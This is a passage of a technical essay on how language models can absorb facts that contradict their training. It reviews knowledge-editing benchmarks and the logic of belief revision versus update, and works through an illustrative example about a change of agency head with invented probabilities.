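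Hase and colleagues criticize editing requests for lacking context. A request to complete "The head of the agency is" with "Bianchi" would be the same for a correction and for a handover, so it gives neither the editing method nor the people evaluating it a way to determine whether the model should still say that Rossi once led the agency.

In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made an unedited model, Qwen-2.5-7B, begin its answers with false statements, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. As it continued, the model contradicted the statement in 95.6% of cases. When the researchers also supplied an invented story explaining the change, for example that the tower was moved to Rome under a diplomatic agreement, the figure fell to 6.6%. One plausible reason is that the story lets the old belief remain true of the past, so the model no longer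 has to choose between the old belief and the new statement. But the statements were false, so the result also suggests that an invented history can lead a model to give up a correct belief.

Hase and colleagues point out that almost all evaluations of editing replace a true answer with a false one, although earlier research had found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a method can correct errors. Hase and colleagues also have good reason to doubt tests that use news from after the training cutoff instead. A misunderstanding may come from years of text repeating the same error, whereas the old text about Rossi, if she has since been replaced, was correct when people wrote it.

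RippleEdits, a set of about 5,000 edits that Cohen and colleagues built from Wikidata, includes edits of both kinds. Some represent recent facts that a model would not have learned. Others represent corrections, but the researchers created these by replacing true facts with false ones, such as making London the capital of France. To find recent facts, they sampled Wikidata entries modified during a 250-day period after July 2022. In bitemporal databases, the modification date is called a transaction time. It records when an entry changed, so the sample could also include an old fact that a volunteer entered during that period.

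### Do the consequences follow?

Hase and colleagues tested knock-on effects in an artificial world where they could calculate the right answers. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about people and things from Wikidata. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person had studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers then edited individual facts and compared the model's answers with those of an ideal reasoner given the same sentences and the same edit.

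The model learned every edited fact but not what followed from it. In one case, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the edited model did not make that inference. Across all cases where an edit should have changed a related answer about the same subject, accuracy on that answer fell from 97% to 1%. The model was tiny and the researchers used only one editing method, so larger models may do better.

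The ideal reasoner in this experiment uses conditioning, which means adjusting probabilities based on evidence. It treats an edit as many additional observations of a fact that never changes, and it cannot represent someone who has changed jobs. The experiment therefore tests revision, although people often edit models because the world has changed.

Tests on larger models have given mixed results. Cohen and colleagues wrote six kinds of question for RippleEdits. Four check whether the consequences of an edit follow. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, "Prince Roger Nelson" should have that sibling too. The other two check whether unrelated facts survive, such as who Prince's mother and other siblings are. The three editing methods they tried often failed these tests. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best, which is encouraging for supplied documents,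 though it left plenty of room for improvement.

More recent editing methods have not solved the problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues applied five methods to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7% went from right to wrong. Their own method improved both figures, but both kinds of error remained.

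*SUIT* (2025) reports results separately for each kind of question, using 100 edits about popular subjects. AlphaEdit, a leading method, scored 100% at preserving the other items in a list, such as Prince's existing siblings, but only 21% on logical consequences. Models edited with any of the three methods tested failed every question that reached the edited fact through a different subject, such as one that asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records instead of naming Prince.

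### Does the old fact survive as history?

If Bianchi has replaced Rossi as head, an edited model should still name Rossi when asked who was head in March 2025. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to test editing methods for this. They argued that the field had confused correcting errors with recording changes, and that only corrections should erase the old answer.

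The AToKe test contains 8,820 sequences of dated facts, such as the successive heads of a government. The researchers took the facts from YAGO, a database built largely from Wikipedia, and kept only sequences that GPT-J had some knowledge of. After updating the model from one fact in a sequence to the next, they asked about both the current period and the earlier one. An editing method called ROME gave the right current answer 99.99% of the time and the right historical answer 2.41% of the time. The other methods did no better on the historical questions, even though the edits included dates for the new facts.

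Repeated edits to the same fact lowered accuracy further. When Yin and colleagues edited a fact several times in a row and then asked about all the earlier periods, no method got even 0.3% of the answers right. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) describes the same failure in a newer method, WISE. After a series of edits, the model gave the most recent answer whatever date the question named.

Yin and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, METO, which edits in the old fact alongside the new one and trains the model to predict the dates of each. With METO, ROME's historical accuracy rose to about 20% with almost no loss of accuracy on current facts. Another method, MEMIT, reached 30% on historical facts, but its accuracy on current facts dropped from 99.7% to 86.4%.

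*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this is so hard. A language model processes text in a series of layers. In Llama 3, the early layers retrieve information about the subject of a question in almost the same form whatever date the question mentions, and the date affects the answer only in later layers. Common editing methods write the new fact into the early layers, where the date has little effect, so a single edit cannot store one answer for 2023 and another for 2025.

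They write one value that the later layers can read in different ways, and adjust it until the model gives the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later date or when the question has no date. They tested this method on 1,000 records from TimeConflict, a collection of more than 22,000 changes, which they built from the start and end dates in Wikidata.

| Method | Later date | Earlier date | Both dates right | No date |
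|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 19.4% | 34.1% |
| METO | 30.5% | 39.7% | 13.1% | 20.4% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 37.4% | 61.7% |

Even the best method got both answers right for little more than a third of the records. The historical scores are much higher than ROME's in the earlier test partly because the researchers had every method write in both the old fact and the new one. They had to, because the unedited model knew the old answer for only 15.7% of the records. The test covers just one change per subject, so it doesn't show whether a model could keep track of a long line of agency heads.

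Both AToKe and TimeConflict assume that the old answer was once true. Yin and colleagues deliberately left out the model's original errors. A method that always preserved the old answer as history would do well on these tests, but it would also list Rossi as a former head if she had never held the post. To catch that failure, researchers would need to start with errors a model already makes, correct them, and check that the model no longer gives the old answer for any date.

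## Does the distinction survive once beliefs carry dates?

"Rossi heads the agency" can be true one year and false the next, but the truth of "Rossi headed the agency in March 2025" doesn't change over time. An agent whose beliefs all carried dates, like the entries in a bitemporal database, could therefore hold mistaken beliefs but not outdated ones. Such an agent might need only revision, and update might just be revision with the dates left out.

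Much of this is right, and a single operation can handle both revision and update. But an agent that receives unexpected news still has to decide whether it was wrong before or the world has recently changed, even when its beliefs carry dates.

### The case for two operations

Delgrande, Nayak and Pagnucco (2004) set out the standard view that revision and update are fundamentally different forms of belief change. According to Areces and Becher, many researchers concluded that the two could not be compared.

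In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* (1999), Friedman and Halpern think the formal differences between revision and update are less important than they look. Only revision needs statements whose truth does not vary, but they trace this largely to the choice of language. They regard revision's ability to repair inconsistent beliefs as a flaw in AGM, because an agent with such beliefs treats every world as completely implausible, yet must rank those worlds to become consistent again. AGM revision also needs to compare every pair of worlds, but other researchers had already developed forms of revision that allow unordered pairs.

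### One operation on whole histories

Friedman and Halpern rank histories rather than worlds. A history describes the state of the world at every moment, together with what the agent observes. Their method has four steps:

1. Set out all the histories that could occur.
2. Rank them by plausibility before the agent observes anything. The ranking need not use numbers, and it may leave some histories unordered.
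3. After each observation, discard every history in which the agent would not have made it. Keep the order of the others.
4. Believe whatever is true in the most plausible histories that remain.

This is conditioning with a ranking instead of probabilities. Friedman and Halpern proved that revision and update both work this way but start from different initial rankings.

To obtain revision, they require each statement to stay true or stay false throughout a history. They also require a ranking that compares every pair of histories and gives every consistent statement some plausibility. The world itself may still change. In one of their examples, someone looks for faulty components in a circuit by trying different inputs. The signals on the wires change from test to test, but the faults do not, so statements about faults meet the first requirement.

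To obtain update, they allow every sequence of states, or history, and rank the histories by plausibility. If two histories begin alike, the one with the smaller change where they first differ is more plausible, whatever happens afterwards. The most plausible histories are therefore those that put off abnormal events for as long as possible.

This can lead to strange conclusions. In their borrowed-car example, a woman parks her car outside her house with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but then she notices the tank is no longer full. Perhaps her husband, who also has keys, went for a drive. An agent that updates cannot accept this explanation, because it ranks a history higher the later its first abnormal event occurs. The drive would have happened while she was indoors, so the agent prefers a history in which the car stayed put and the fuel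 vanished a moment ago.

Friedman and Halpern concede that this result depends partly on how they represent update, since Katsuno and Mendelzon's account describes only one change at a time. The deeper cause is that the result of an update depends only on what the agent believes at that moment. The woman had the same beliefs about the car when she came out as when she parked it, so she must react to the missing fuel as she would have when she parked, before anyone had a chance to borrow the car.

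A model that handled the document about Bianchi in this way would place the end of Rossi's term just before the document's date. Some agents' memory systems make a similar error.

### Adding dates to update

Friedman and Halpern then take a system that performs update and replace each statement with a dated version for each time. "The block is on the table" becomes "the block is on the table at time 1", "the block is on the table at time 2" and so on. This changes the language but not the histories or their ranking, and the truth of each statement no longer varies within a history.

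The dated system comes very close to AGM revision. It still fails only one requirement outright, because its ranking does not compare every pair of histories. It meets another requirement, on observations, only in a weaker form. Revision lets an agent observe any consistent statement, which with dated statements would include observing at time 1 what is true at time 2, but the original agent could observe only the present. Friedman and Halpern consider neither shortcoming serious. The first disappears if revision may use a partial ranking, and they can repair the second by adding histories.

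The first shortcoming accounts for the whole difference in the example of the two factories. Suppose an agent believes that exactly one factory is running at noon, and at one o'clock it learns that A is running. Two of the histories that fit are "only A runs throughout" and "only B runs at noon, and both run at one". Update's ranking leaves these two unordered because they begin in different states, so the agent keeps both and has no view about whether B is running.

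A ranking that compares every pair of histories cannot produce that result. Before the news, the agent found "only A, throughout" and "only B, throughout" equally plausible, and both more plausible than any history in which A started up unprompted. The news rules out "only B, throughout", but "only A, throughout" still ranks above the history in which A started. The agent therefore concludes that B is idle, as it would by revising. Revision and update can use the same language once beliefs carry dates, but they still rank histories differently, and here the two rankings lead to different beliefs about B.

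### Rossi and Bianchi with dates

Suppose an accurate document states that Bianchi heads the agency in June 2026. With dates attached, it does not contradict the belief that Rossi headed the agency in March 2025. It contradicts only the expectation that she would still be there. If the only candidates are Rossi and Bianchi, there are four histories to consider:

| Head in March 2025 | Head in June 2026 | What happened | Does it fit the document? |
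|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi | Rossi | No change, no error | No |
| Rossi | Bianchi | Bianchi replaced Rossi | Yes |
| Bianchi | Bianchi | The model was wrong about Rossi | Yes |
| Bianchi | Rossi | The model was wrong, and Rossi came later | No |

Before it reads the document, the model should rank the first history as the most plausible. The document rules out that history, leaving a succession or an error. If the model had ranked the succession higher, it should believe that Rossi headed the agency in March 2025. If it had ranked the error higher, it should believe that Bianchi did. If it had ranked them equally, it should name Bianchi for June 2026 and leave open who headed the agency in March 2025.

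Conditioning also handles Rossi's birthplace. In any possible history, her birthplace is the same in 2025 and 2026, so if the document is right about Bologna, the model was wrong about Turin. Conditioning therefore gives the same result as revision for the birthplace, and can give the same result as update for the head of the agency.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's update has trouble with facts like birthplaces, because it treats every sequence of states as possible. Friedman and Halpern make the same point about death. Someone who thinks Mr. Bond may be dead, and then sees him alive, should drop the possibility that he had died. Update instead requires a path from each earlier possibility to the new observation, including the one in which he was dead. Once the agent knows some changes cannot happen, postulate U8 no longer holds.

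This framework needs one adjustment before it can be applied to a language model, because Friedman and Halpern assume that whatever the agent observes is true. If the model's training text about Rossi counted as an observation, the model could never come to reject it as false. What the model learned in training therefore has to enter the ranking as plausible rather than observed.

### How far do the two operations coincide?

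In *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, Peppas and Williams (1995) connected revision and update without using histories. They proved that an agent can update by revising each possible world separately, as if it were certain of that world, and then believing only what all the results have in common. They called this rule the Winslett Identity. Every revision function yields an update operator under this rule, and every update operator in their version of the theory can be obtained this way.

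Revision can also be constructed from update. Becher (1995), in *Unified Semantics for Revision and Update or the Theory of Lazy Update*, starts with update's separate rankings but compares distances across all of them, as the factory table did for revision. Becher proved that this "lazy update" satisfies all eight AGM postulates and gives the same result as ordinary update when the agent's beliefs allow only one possible state of the world.

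Becher's example already involves the past. Someone moves into a new office knowing only that it has ants now if and only if it has had them before, and then sees an ant. Under revision, the person concludes that the office has had ants before. Update leaves that open, since the ant may have come in for the leftovers of yesterday's party.

In their later work, Areces and Becher call the operation analytic revision and extend it to languages with infinitely many basic statements. They prove that it corresponds to the AGM postulates plus two new ones, which govern how revisions of different belief states relate. For a single, fixed belief state, analytic revision is equivalent to AGM revision. The extra postulates matter only in comparisons between agents with different beliefs, or between one agent's beliefs before and after a change.

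The same qualification applies to *Revision vs. Update* by Peppas, Nayak and colleagues (1996), which showed that the construction for update can reproduce the results of revision. They concluded that for a fixed set of beliefs K, "revising K is much the same as updating K" (quoted in Bonanno, 2024, *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*). This does not conflict with Revesz's proof that no operator can satisfy R1, R2, R3 and U8 together, because that proof compares agents who start with different beliefs.

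Bonanno reaches the same conclusion with a framework that covers both operations. An agent holds conditional beliefs of the form "if this were the case, that would be the case", and after learning a statement it believes whatever it already thought would hold if the statement were true. Revision and update differ only in two properties of these conditionals, both of which are stronger for revision.

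Bonanno illustrates this with two rooms, A and B, whose lights are either both on or both off. If a camera shows that the light in B is on, and the agent is certain that nobody has entered either room, the light in A must be on too. If the agent instead sees a robot enter B and set off a motion-activated switch, the light in A may be on or off. In the formal model, the two cases differ in which world with B's light on counts as closest to "both off". It is "both on" in the camera case and "only B on" in the robot case.

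One mathematical structure can therefore represent both revision and update, but much depends on how the closest world is chosen. For the camera, "closest" cannot mean "reached by the smallest physical change", since turning on one light is a smaller change than turning on two. Bonanno also treats U8, the postulate that produces the clash in Revesz's proof, as a condition on how to interpret update rather than as an axiom. An agent cannot use these results to determine whether it is looking at a photograph or a robot.

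### The same contrast in probabilities

The philosopher David Lewis described a similar contrast for degrees of belief, between conditioning and imaging, in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* (1976). Conditioning on a statement removes the worlds in which it is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Imaging instead moves the probability of each world in which the statement is false to the closest world in which it is true. Later work on revision and update cites Lewis's paper, including *Is Revision a Special Kind of Update?* (Nayak, 2011).

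Suppose an agent assigns 70% probability to "only A runs" and 30% to "only B runs", and then learns that A is running. If it conditions, "only A" rises to 100%, so the agent is certain that B is idle. If it uses imaging, the 30% moves from "only B" to "both run", so the probability that B is running stays at 30%, as it should if the owner ordered the staff to run A.

Dates bring the two methods together. Suppose the 70% and 30% describe noon, the agent learns at one o'clock that A is running, and B has not changed in between. Suppose too that A would have stayed on if it was already running. The answer then depends on how likely A was to start up in that hour if it was idle:

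| Chance that an idle A would have started | Probability that only A is running | Probability that both are running |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 70% | 30% |

In the middle row, the history in which A started has a probability of 30% × 5%, or 1.5%, and the history in which A was running all along has a probability of 70%. The first is about 2.1% of their 71.5% total. The top row matches ordinary conditioning on the present and the bottom row matches imaging, but every row comes from conditioning on histories. Revision and update are two ends of a scale, and most news about a changing world falls between them.

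### Lang's objection

The bottom row applies only if the agent knows that something will make the statement true. In *Belief Update Revisited* (2007), Lang argues that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update is suitable only in this situation. The new statement in an update is the effect of the action "make this true", not something the agent has observed. Lang compares an update to sending out a robot with orders to bring about a result, whatever it finds, without reporting back.

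One of Lang's examples is close to the case of Rossi and Bianchi. On Monday, Alice heads the computer science lab and Bob heads the mathematics lab. On Tuesday, the agent learns that one of them has resigned, but not which. On Wednesday, it learns that Charles now heads the mathematics lab. Lab heads tend to stay for a long time, so the natural conclusion is that Bob resigned and Alice still heads her lab.

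Under revision with dated beliefs, the agent still believes on Tuesday that Alice and Bob were both in post on Monday, but now also believes that exactly one of them remains. On Wednesday it learns that Bob has gone, so it concludes that Alice stayed.

Update gives the wrong result for Wednesday. It treats Tuesday's two possibilities separately, and in one of them Alice has resigned and Bob is still in charge. Charles's arrival changes that possibility into one where Alice and Bob have both gone, but cannot rule it out, so the agent no longer knows whether Alice heads her lab. That would be reasonable if the agent had removed Bob and appointed Charles itself without checking who was in charge, but here it only heard the news.

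Update can have this problem even when the agent sees the world change. In another example, the agent knows that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and then sees Bob walk out. The agent can infer that Alice was not there, but update concludes only that Bob is out.

Lang maintains that revision and update can both deal with a changing world but need different kinds of information. It is therefore misleading to say that revision is for unchanging worlds and update for changing ones. An agent that acts and then checks the results needs both operations, first updating to predict the effects and then revising the prediction in light of what it sees. However, Friedman and Halpern note that earlier work had found some of update's postulates problematic even when update is read as an action.

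### A document is an observation

Lang did not discuss language models, but the objection applies to them. A model that reads "Bianchi heads the agency" has observed a sentence, not changed who heads the agency. Even if the sentence reports a change in the world, the model should use it to reason backwards about what must have happened, which Katsuno and Mendelzon's operator does not allow. The operator would suit an AI agent that replaces Rossi's name with Bianchi's in a staff directory and needs to predict what the directory will contain. To check whether the edit worked, the agent would have to read the directory, which would be an observation.

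If Bianchi has replaced Rossi, the model should still end up with the beliefs an update is meant to produce. But to do so, it has to work out which history best explains the document, and neither standard revision nor standard update is enough for that.

One reason is that both assume that an observation tells the agent nothing beyond its content. Friedman and Halpern call this a strong assumption because most observations carry further information. A trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston has also learned something about Nepal, perhaps that it has cable television. In another of their examples, a woman is often outdoors and seldom in the basement, but her children often leave the basement light on. If the light is on, she is probably outdoors, but if she sees that it is on, she is probably in the basement.

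Documents carry much of this further information. A newspaper is more likely to report who runs an agency when that person has just taken over, so a news story naming Bianchi is some evidence of a succession even if it never mentions Rossi. A staff directory that has listed Bianchi since 2024 suggests an error. Either source might contain the sentence "Bianchi heads the agency", and a model that considered only that sentence would have to treat the two sources alike.

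Friedman and Halpern's framework can accommodate this, because in it the agent conditions on having made an observation rather than on the statement observed. They recommend estimating how likely each observation would be in each situation, as is done in control theory. For a document, this means estimating how likely a page with this wording, date and publisher would be to have reached the model if Rossi had left, if she had never held the post, or if the page were false. Allowing for a false page requires dropping the assumption that observations are always true.

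The initial ranking still has to come from somewhere. Even a world with only two possible states has infinitely many histories, and nobody can rank them one by one. Friedman and Halpern suggest assuming that the plausibility of a change depends only on the current state, so that the agent has to judge individual changes rather than whole histories. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, argues that routine belief change has elements of both revision and update, and proposes a model that combines them.

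## How can one infer that the world has changed?

A document may name Bianchi as head of the agency without mentioning a handover. A model that concludes there was one is inferring an event it did not observe. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, call this kind of inference "event abduction". Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. A useful method also has to weigh the possibility of an unseen event against the possibilities that the earlier information was mistaken or that the document is false.

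### Ranking the possible events

In one of Boutilier's examples, a warehouse manager has heard a forecast of snow on Route 1 and expects the day's trucks to be late. Then one arrives on time. Either the driver sped through the snow or it never snowed. If the second explanation is more plausible, the manager should stop believing it snowed and expect the other trucks to be on time too. The truck's arrival is a change in the world, but the right response includes correcting an old belief.

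Boutilier had already argued, in *Abduction to Plausible Causes* (1995), that an agent should explain an observation by the events that might have caused it, then predict what else those events would have brought about. His generalized update adds the possibility that the agent was wrong about the starting point. The agent gives a rank to each starting situation, to each event that could happen there, and to each outcome the event could have. Rank 0 is what the agent expects, and higher numbers are less plausible. It adds up the three ranks and believes the explanation with the lowest total:

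κ(w → v by e) = κ(w) + μ(e, given w) + κ(v, given w and e)

In this formula, w is the starting situation, e is the event, v is the outcome, and κ and μ are the ranks. Adding ranks corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and Boutilier gives the matching probability formula, Pr(w) × Pr(e | w) × Pr(v | w, e).

He illustrates the method with a woman who thinks she left her book on the patio (rank 0), although she may have left it indoors (rank 1). Rain has rank 1 and the lawn sprinkler rank 2. Either would wet the grass, but only rain would wet a book on the patio. She looks out and sees wet grass.

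| Where the book was | What happened | Total rank | State of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patio | Rain | 1 | Wet |
| Patio | Sprinkler | 2 | Dry |
| Indoors | Rain | 2 | Dry |
| Indoors | Sprinkler | 3 | Dry |

The first row has the lowest total, so she concludes that it rained and the book is wet. If she also learns that the book is dry, the first row is ruled out and the next two tie, so she is unsure where the book was. If the sprinkler had rank 3 rather than 2, she would instead conclude that the book had been indoors all along. Making one event slightly less plausible is therefore enough for her to treat a report of a change as evidence that she had been mistaken.

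Katsuno and Mendelzon's update cannot make this kind of inference, just as it could not drop the possibility that Mr. Bond had died. In Boutilier's example, someone dips litmus paper into a beaker that holds either an acid or a base, and the paper turns blue, which indicates a base. Generalized update rules out the acid, while Katsuno and Mendelzon's update keeps the far-fetched possibility that the beaker held an acid and, say, somebody switched the contents. Boutilier proves that generalized update gives the same result as letting the beliefs evolve for a moment without any observation, then revising them by what the agent observed. AGM revision is the special case in which nothing happens. Katsuno and Mendelzon's update is the special case in which the agent treats every starting situation as either fully plausible or impossible, so it has no second-best situation to fall back on when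 it turns out to be wrong.

Boutilier's agent never doubts an observation, but his litmus example suggests how to account for false documents. In it, the paper turns green if the test fails, which happens occasionally, or if the beaker contains kryptonite. An agent that sees green paper has to decide which explanation is less implausible. By analogy, a language model can treat an author's mistake as one possible explanation for the sentence "Bianchi heads the agency" in a document. Boutilier's later *A Unified Model of Qualitative Belief Change* allows for noisy observations. *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (2016) presents a probabilistic model inspired by that paper and uses such noise to represent untrustworthy informants as well as faulty sensors.

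Boutilier takes the ranks for events and outcomes as given, and he admits that an agent might need to revise them. *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2015) requires even more ranks, since its agent ranks every action and every state at each point in time.

### Assuming as few changes as possible

Someone who has no list of possible events can still assume that most things stay as they are. *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang, 2024) develops this idea. (The online copy is dated 2024, but the latest works it cites are from 1995.) The reasoner starts with observations made at known times and looks for unexplained changes, or "surprises", that would make the observations consistent. It leaves out any change it does not need and gives the interval in which each surprise must have occurred. Filling in a history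 this way, when the reasoner has not acted, is usually called extrapolation.

In their example, somebody says that a cat named Albert was asleep in the house at 6:00, and the narrator knows that another cat, Bart, was asleep there at 6:15. At 6:20 the narrator sees a cat in the garden but can't tell which. Either Albert went out in the last 20 minutes or Bart went out in the last five. If both cats are equally likely to leave in any given minute, and that chance is small, the probability that a cat has left is roughly proportional to the time since it was last reported asleep. The cat in the garden is therefore 80% likely to be Albert and 20% likely to be Bart. For the odds to be even, Bart would have to be four times as likely as Albert to leave in any given minute.

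More than one explanation can remain after the reasoner rules out those with unnecessary changes. In Lang's example of the two laboratories, Alice and Bob are in charge on Monday, one of them has resigned by Tuesday, and Charles has Bob's job on Wednesday. Bob's resignation would explain all of this, but it's also possible that Alice resigned on Tuesday and Bob left on Wednesday. The second explanation has no unnecessary change either, because without Alice's departure nobody would have resigned by Tuesday. The reasoner needs probabilities to reject it on the ground that two rare events are much less likely than one.

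Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang assume, as Friedman and Halpern do, that every observation is correct, which is a more serious difficulty for a model reading a document. If the model's stored beliefs count as observations, the reasoner cannot explain the contradiction about Rossi's birthplace.

The method also depends on change being rare. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang show that minimizing change agrees with probability only if each fact is very unlikely to change over the whole period. That may hold for a sleepy cat over a few minutes, but it doesn't hold for the years after a training cutoff. Suppose a model has learned the names of the heads of a hundred agencies, and each head has a 31% chance of having left since. It is then practically impossible that all of them are still in office. About 31 of the names are likely to be out of date, even though the model has no evidence against any particular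 one.

Minimizing change can also fail to single out the right change. In a famous example by Hanks and McDermott, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues retell, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. We expect the person to die, but a story in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the person lives also has just one departure from the normal state of affairs. Preferring the latest possible changes gives the right answer here, but the same preference gave Friedman and Halpern's update the wrong answer about the borrowed car. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report that researchers now favor ruling out changes that no action caused over keeping the number of changes small. This is more useful for a robot that knows its own actions than for a language model, which has no record of what anyone did after its cutoff.

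### How long facts last

A reasoner can estimate how often each kind of fact changes instead of assuming that change is rare. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, worked out how to do this for a robot foreman that decides which trucks to load first. Most planning systems of the time assumed that a fact stayed true until something made it false, but a system may never learn what that cause was. A commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can predict that it will be gone the next time he takes that train, but not who will remove it or when. A system that needs a definite cause before it gives up a belief would believe indefinitely that the newspaper was still there. Dean and Kanazawa (1988) had described this problem a year earlier in *Probabilistic Temporal Reasoning*.

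Their solution is to give each kind of fact a survivor function, which is the chance that the fact still holds after a given time. The simplest is an exponential curve:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the fact was known to hold, and λ (lambda) is a constant rate of change. For example, if the chance that a truck is still waiting at the dock falls by 5% every 15 minutes, it is 95% after 15 minutes and about 81% after an hour.

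The foreman can learn the curve from experience. If it has recorded how long each of 20 trucks waited, the curve stays at 100% up to the shortest wait, then drops by 5 percentage points at each departure. If the waits fall into two clusters, there are probably two kinds of driver, and the foreman should look for a way to tell them apart. A sudden drop suggests a cause the foreman has overlooked, such as an announcement that the factory will close in 15 minutes. Free coffee and donuts would make drivers wait longer, so the curve would fall more slowly.

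A list of an agency's past heads could supply a curve in the same way. If they served four years on average, the change rate is 0.25 a year. The exponential curve is appropriate only if the chance of leaving in the next month does not depend on how long the person has served, but it often does. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang give the example of a bus that comes every 15 minutes, which becomes more likely to appear the longer one has waited. Fixed terms of office are similar. If Rossi began a fixed four-year term in May 2024, she is very likely to be in office in January 2026 and may well be gone by June 2028, but an exponential curve would show the probability that she is still in office declining steadily between those dates.

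The curve also gives the chance that a fact has held without interruption, but sometimes one only wants to know whether it holds now. A parking space that was free at ten o'clock may have filled up and emptied again by noon. This difference matters less for Rossi, because former agency heads seldom return to the post. *Possibilistic decreasing persistence* (2013) uses parking spaces to illustrate an alternative without probabilities, in which certainty that a space is free fades until the reasoner has no view either way.

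Dean and Kanazawa used their curves only to predict forward in time, according to Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang. A model that has read a document contradicting what it learned must also reason backwards, from the document to its possible causes.

### The probabilities for Rossi and Bianchi

The standard way to combine a forecast with an observation is filtering, which in the notation of Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, leaving out the agent's own actions, is:

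b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) × Σ b(s) p(s′ | s)

The reasoner starts with a probability b(s) for each earlier state s. The sum (Σ) over all the earlier states gives the predicted probability of each present state s′. The reasoner multiplies that probability by the chance of making the observation o in s′, then scales the results to add up to 100%. To find out whether Rossi ever had the job, the reasoner should keep the terms of the sum separate, because each term corresponds to a different earlier state.

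This example uses invented numbers. It assumes that 2% of the model's stored beliefs were already wrong at the cutoff, that 3% of claims in documents are false, and that the document is current and concerns the same agency. Heads of agencies change at a rate of 0.25 a year, and 1.5 years have passed. The chance of no change is therefore e^(−0.25 × 1.5), or 68.73%, and the chance of at least one is 31.27%.

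| Explanation | Calculation | Result | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi was head and has left | 0.98 × 0.3127 × 0.97 | 0.297 | 90% |
| Rossi never was head | 0.02 × 0.6873 × 0.97 | 0.013 | 4% |
| The document is false | 0.98 × 0.6873 × 0.03 | 0.020 | 6% |

Before reading the document, the model would have put the chance of a change at 31%. The contradiction raises that to 90%, because the other explanations were much less likely to begin with.

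The birthplace has a change rate of zero, so the first row disappears:

| Explanation | Calculation | Result | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi was never born in Turin | 0.02 × 0.97 | 0.0194 | 40% |
| The document is false | 0.98 × 0.03 | 0.0294 | 60% |

Given these numbers, the model should accept that Bianchi is head but still assign Turin a somewhat higher probability than Bologna. In both tables, an old error is about two-thirds as likely as a false document. The change rate and the elapsed time affect only how much probability goes to a real change instead of to these two explanations.

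The calculation leaves out combinations. The model may have been wrong about Rossi and the agency may also have a new head, or Rossi may have left and the document may name the wrong successor. Including every combination hardly alters the result: the chance of a change is still about 90%, while the chance that the stored belief was wrong rises to 6% and the chance that the document is false to 9%. (These add up to more than 100% because they overlap.)

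It also ignores the name. Strictly, each row needs another factor, the chance that this particular name would appear if that explanation were true. These factors may be similar for an unremarkable name like Bianchi, but they would differ if the document named a famous comedian as head of the agency. If a false document were fifty times as likely as a real succession or an old error to produce that name, the share for a false document would rise from 6% to 76%, and the model should suspect satire.

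### Two claims in one document

The two tables treat the document's claims about the agency and the birthplace separately, which is reasonable if authors make isolated slips. Suppose instead that 97% of documents are entirely accurate and the other 3% are entirely fabricated. An accurate document could contradict the model on both points only if the model was wrong about the birthplace and either wrong or out of date about the agency. The chance of meeting such a document is 0.97 × 0.02 × 0.326, or about 0.6%. The chance of meeting a fabricated document, which would contradict the model on both points, is 3%. So the document is about 83% likely to be a fabrication, and the chance that Bianchi is head falls to about 17%.

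Real documents lie somewhere between these extremes, but the effect has the same direction. The model can use facts that cannot change to test a document. It should trust the document's news less if the two disagree about someone's birthplace, and can trust it more if they agree about many such facts. The test is weak against a careful forger, who would copy the true birthplace and invent only the appointment.

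### When the rates are wrong

Nobody knows these rates exactly. Each row below changes one of the invented numbers and keeps the others the same, to show how much the result depends on it.

| What is different | Change | Old error | False document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Heads change at 0.05 a year | 60% | 16% | 24% |
| 10% of stored beliefs are wrong | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| 20% of documents' claims are false | 63% | 3% | 34% |
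| Only 0.1 years have passed | 33% | 27% | 40% |

Change is still the best explanation in every row except the last. A model can underestimate the change rate by a factor of five, or greatly underestimate the reliability of documents, and still reach the right conclusion about Bianchi, though with less confidence than it should have. Overestimating the rate matters less here, since doubling it to 0.5 a year raises the probability of a change only from 90% to 96%.

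The change rate and the elapsed time enter the calculation only as a product, so underestimating either by the same factor has the same effect. With the original rates, a change becomes more likely than the other two explanations combined after about ten weeks. A model that behaves as if no time had passed since its cutoff assigns no probability to a change. It treats every contradiction like the one about the birthplace, with a 40% chance of an old error and a 60% chance of a false document, and so rejects true news of Rossi's successor as probably false.

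The opposite mistake is to assign a change rate above zero to a fact that cannot change. If the model gave birthplaces a rate of 0.01 a year, or one change a century, it would put a 23% chance on Rossi's birthplace having changed since the cutoff. Even such a low rate matters because the other explanations, an old error or a false document, are also rare.

### What one change implies about the date

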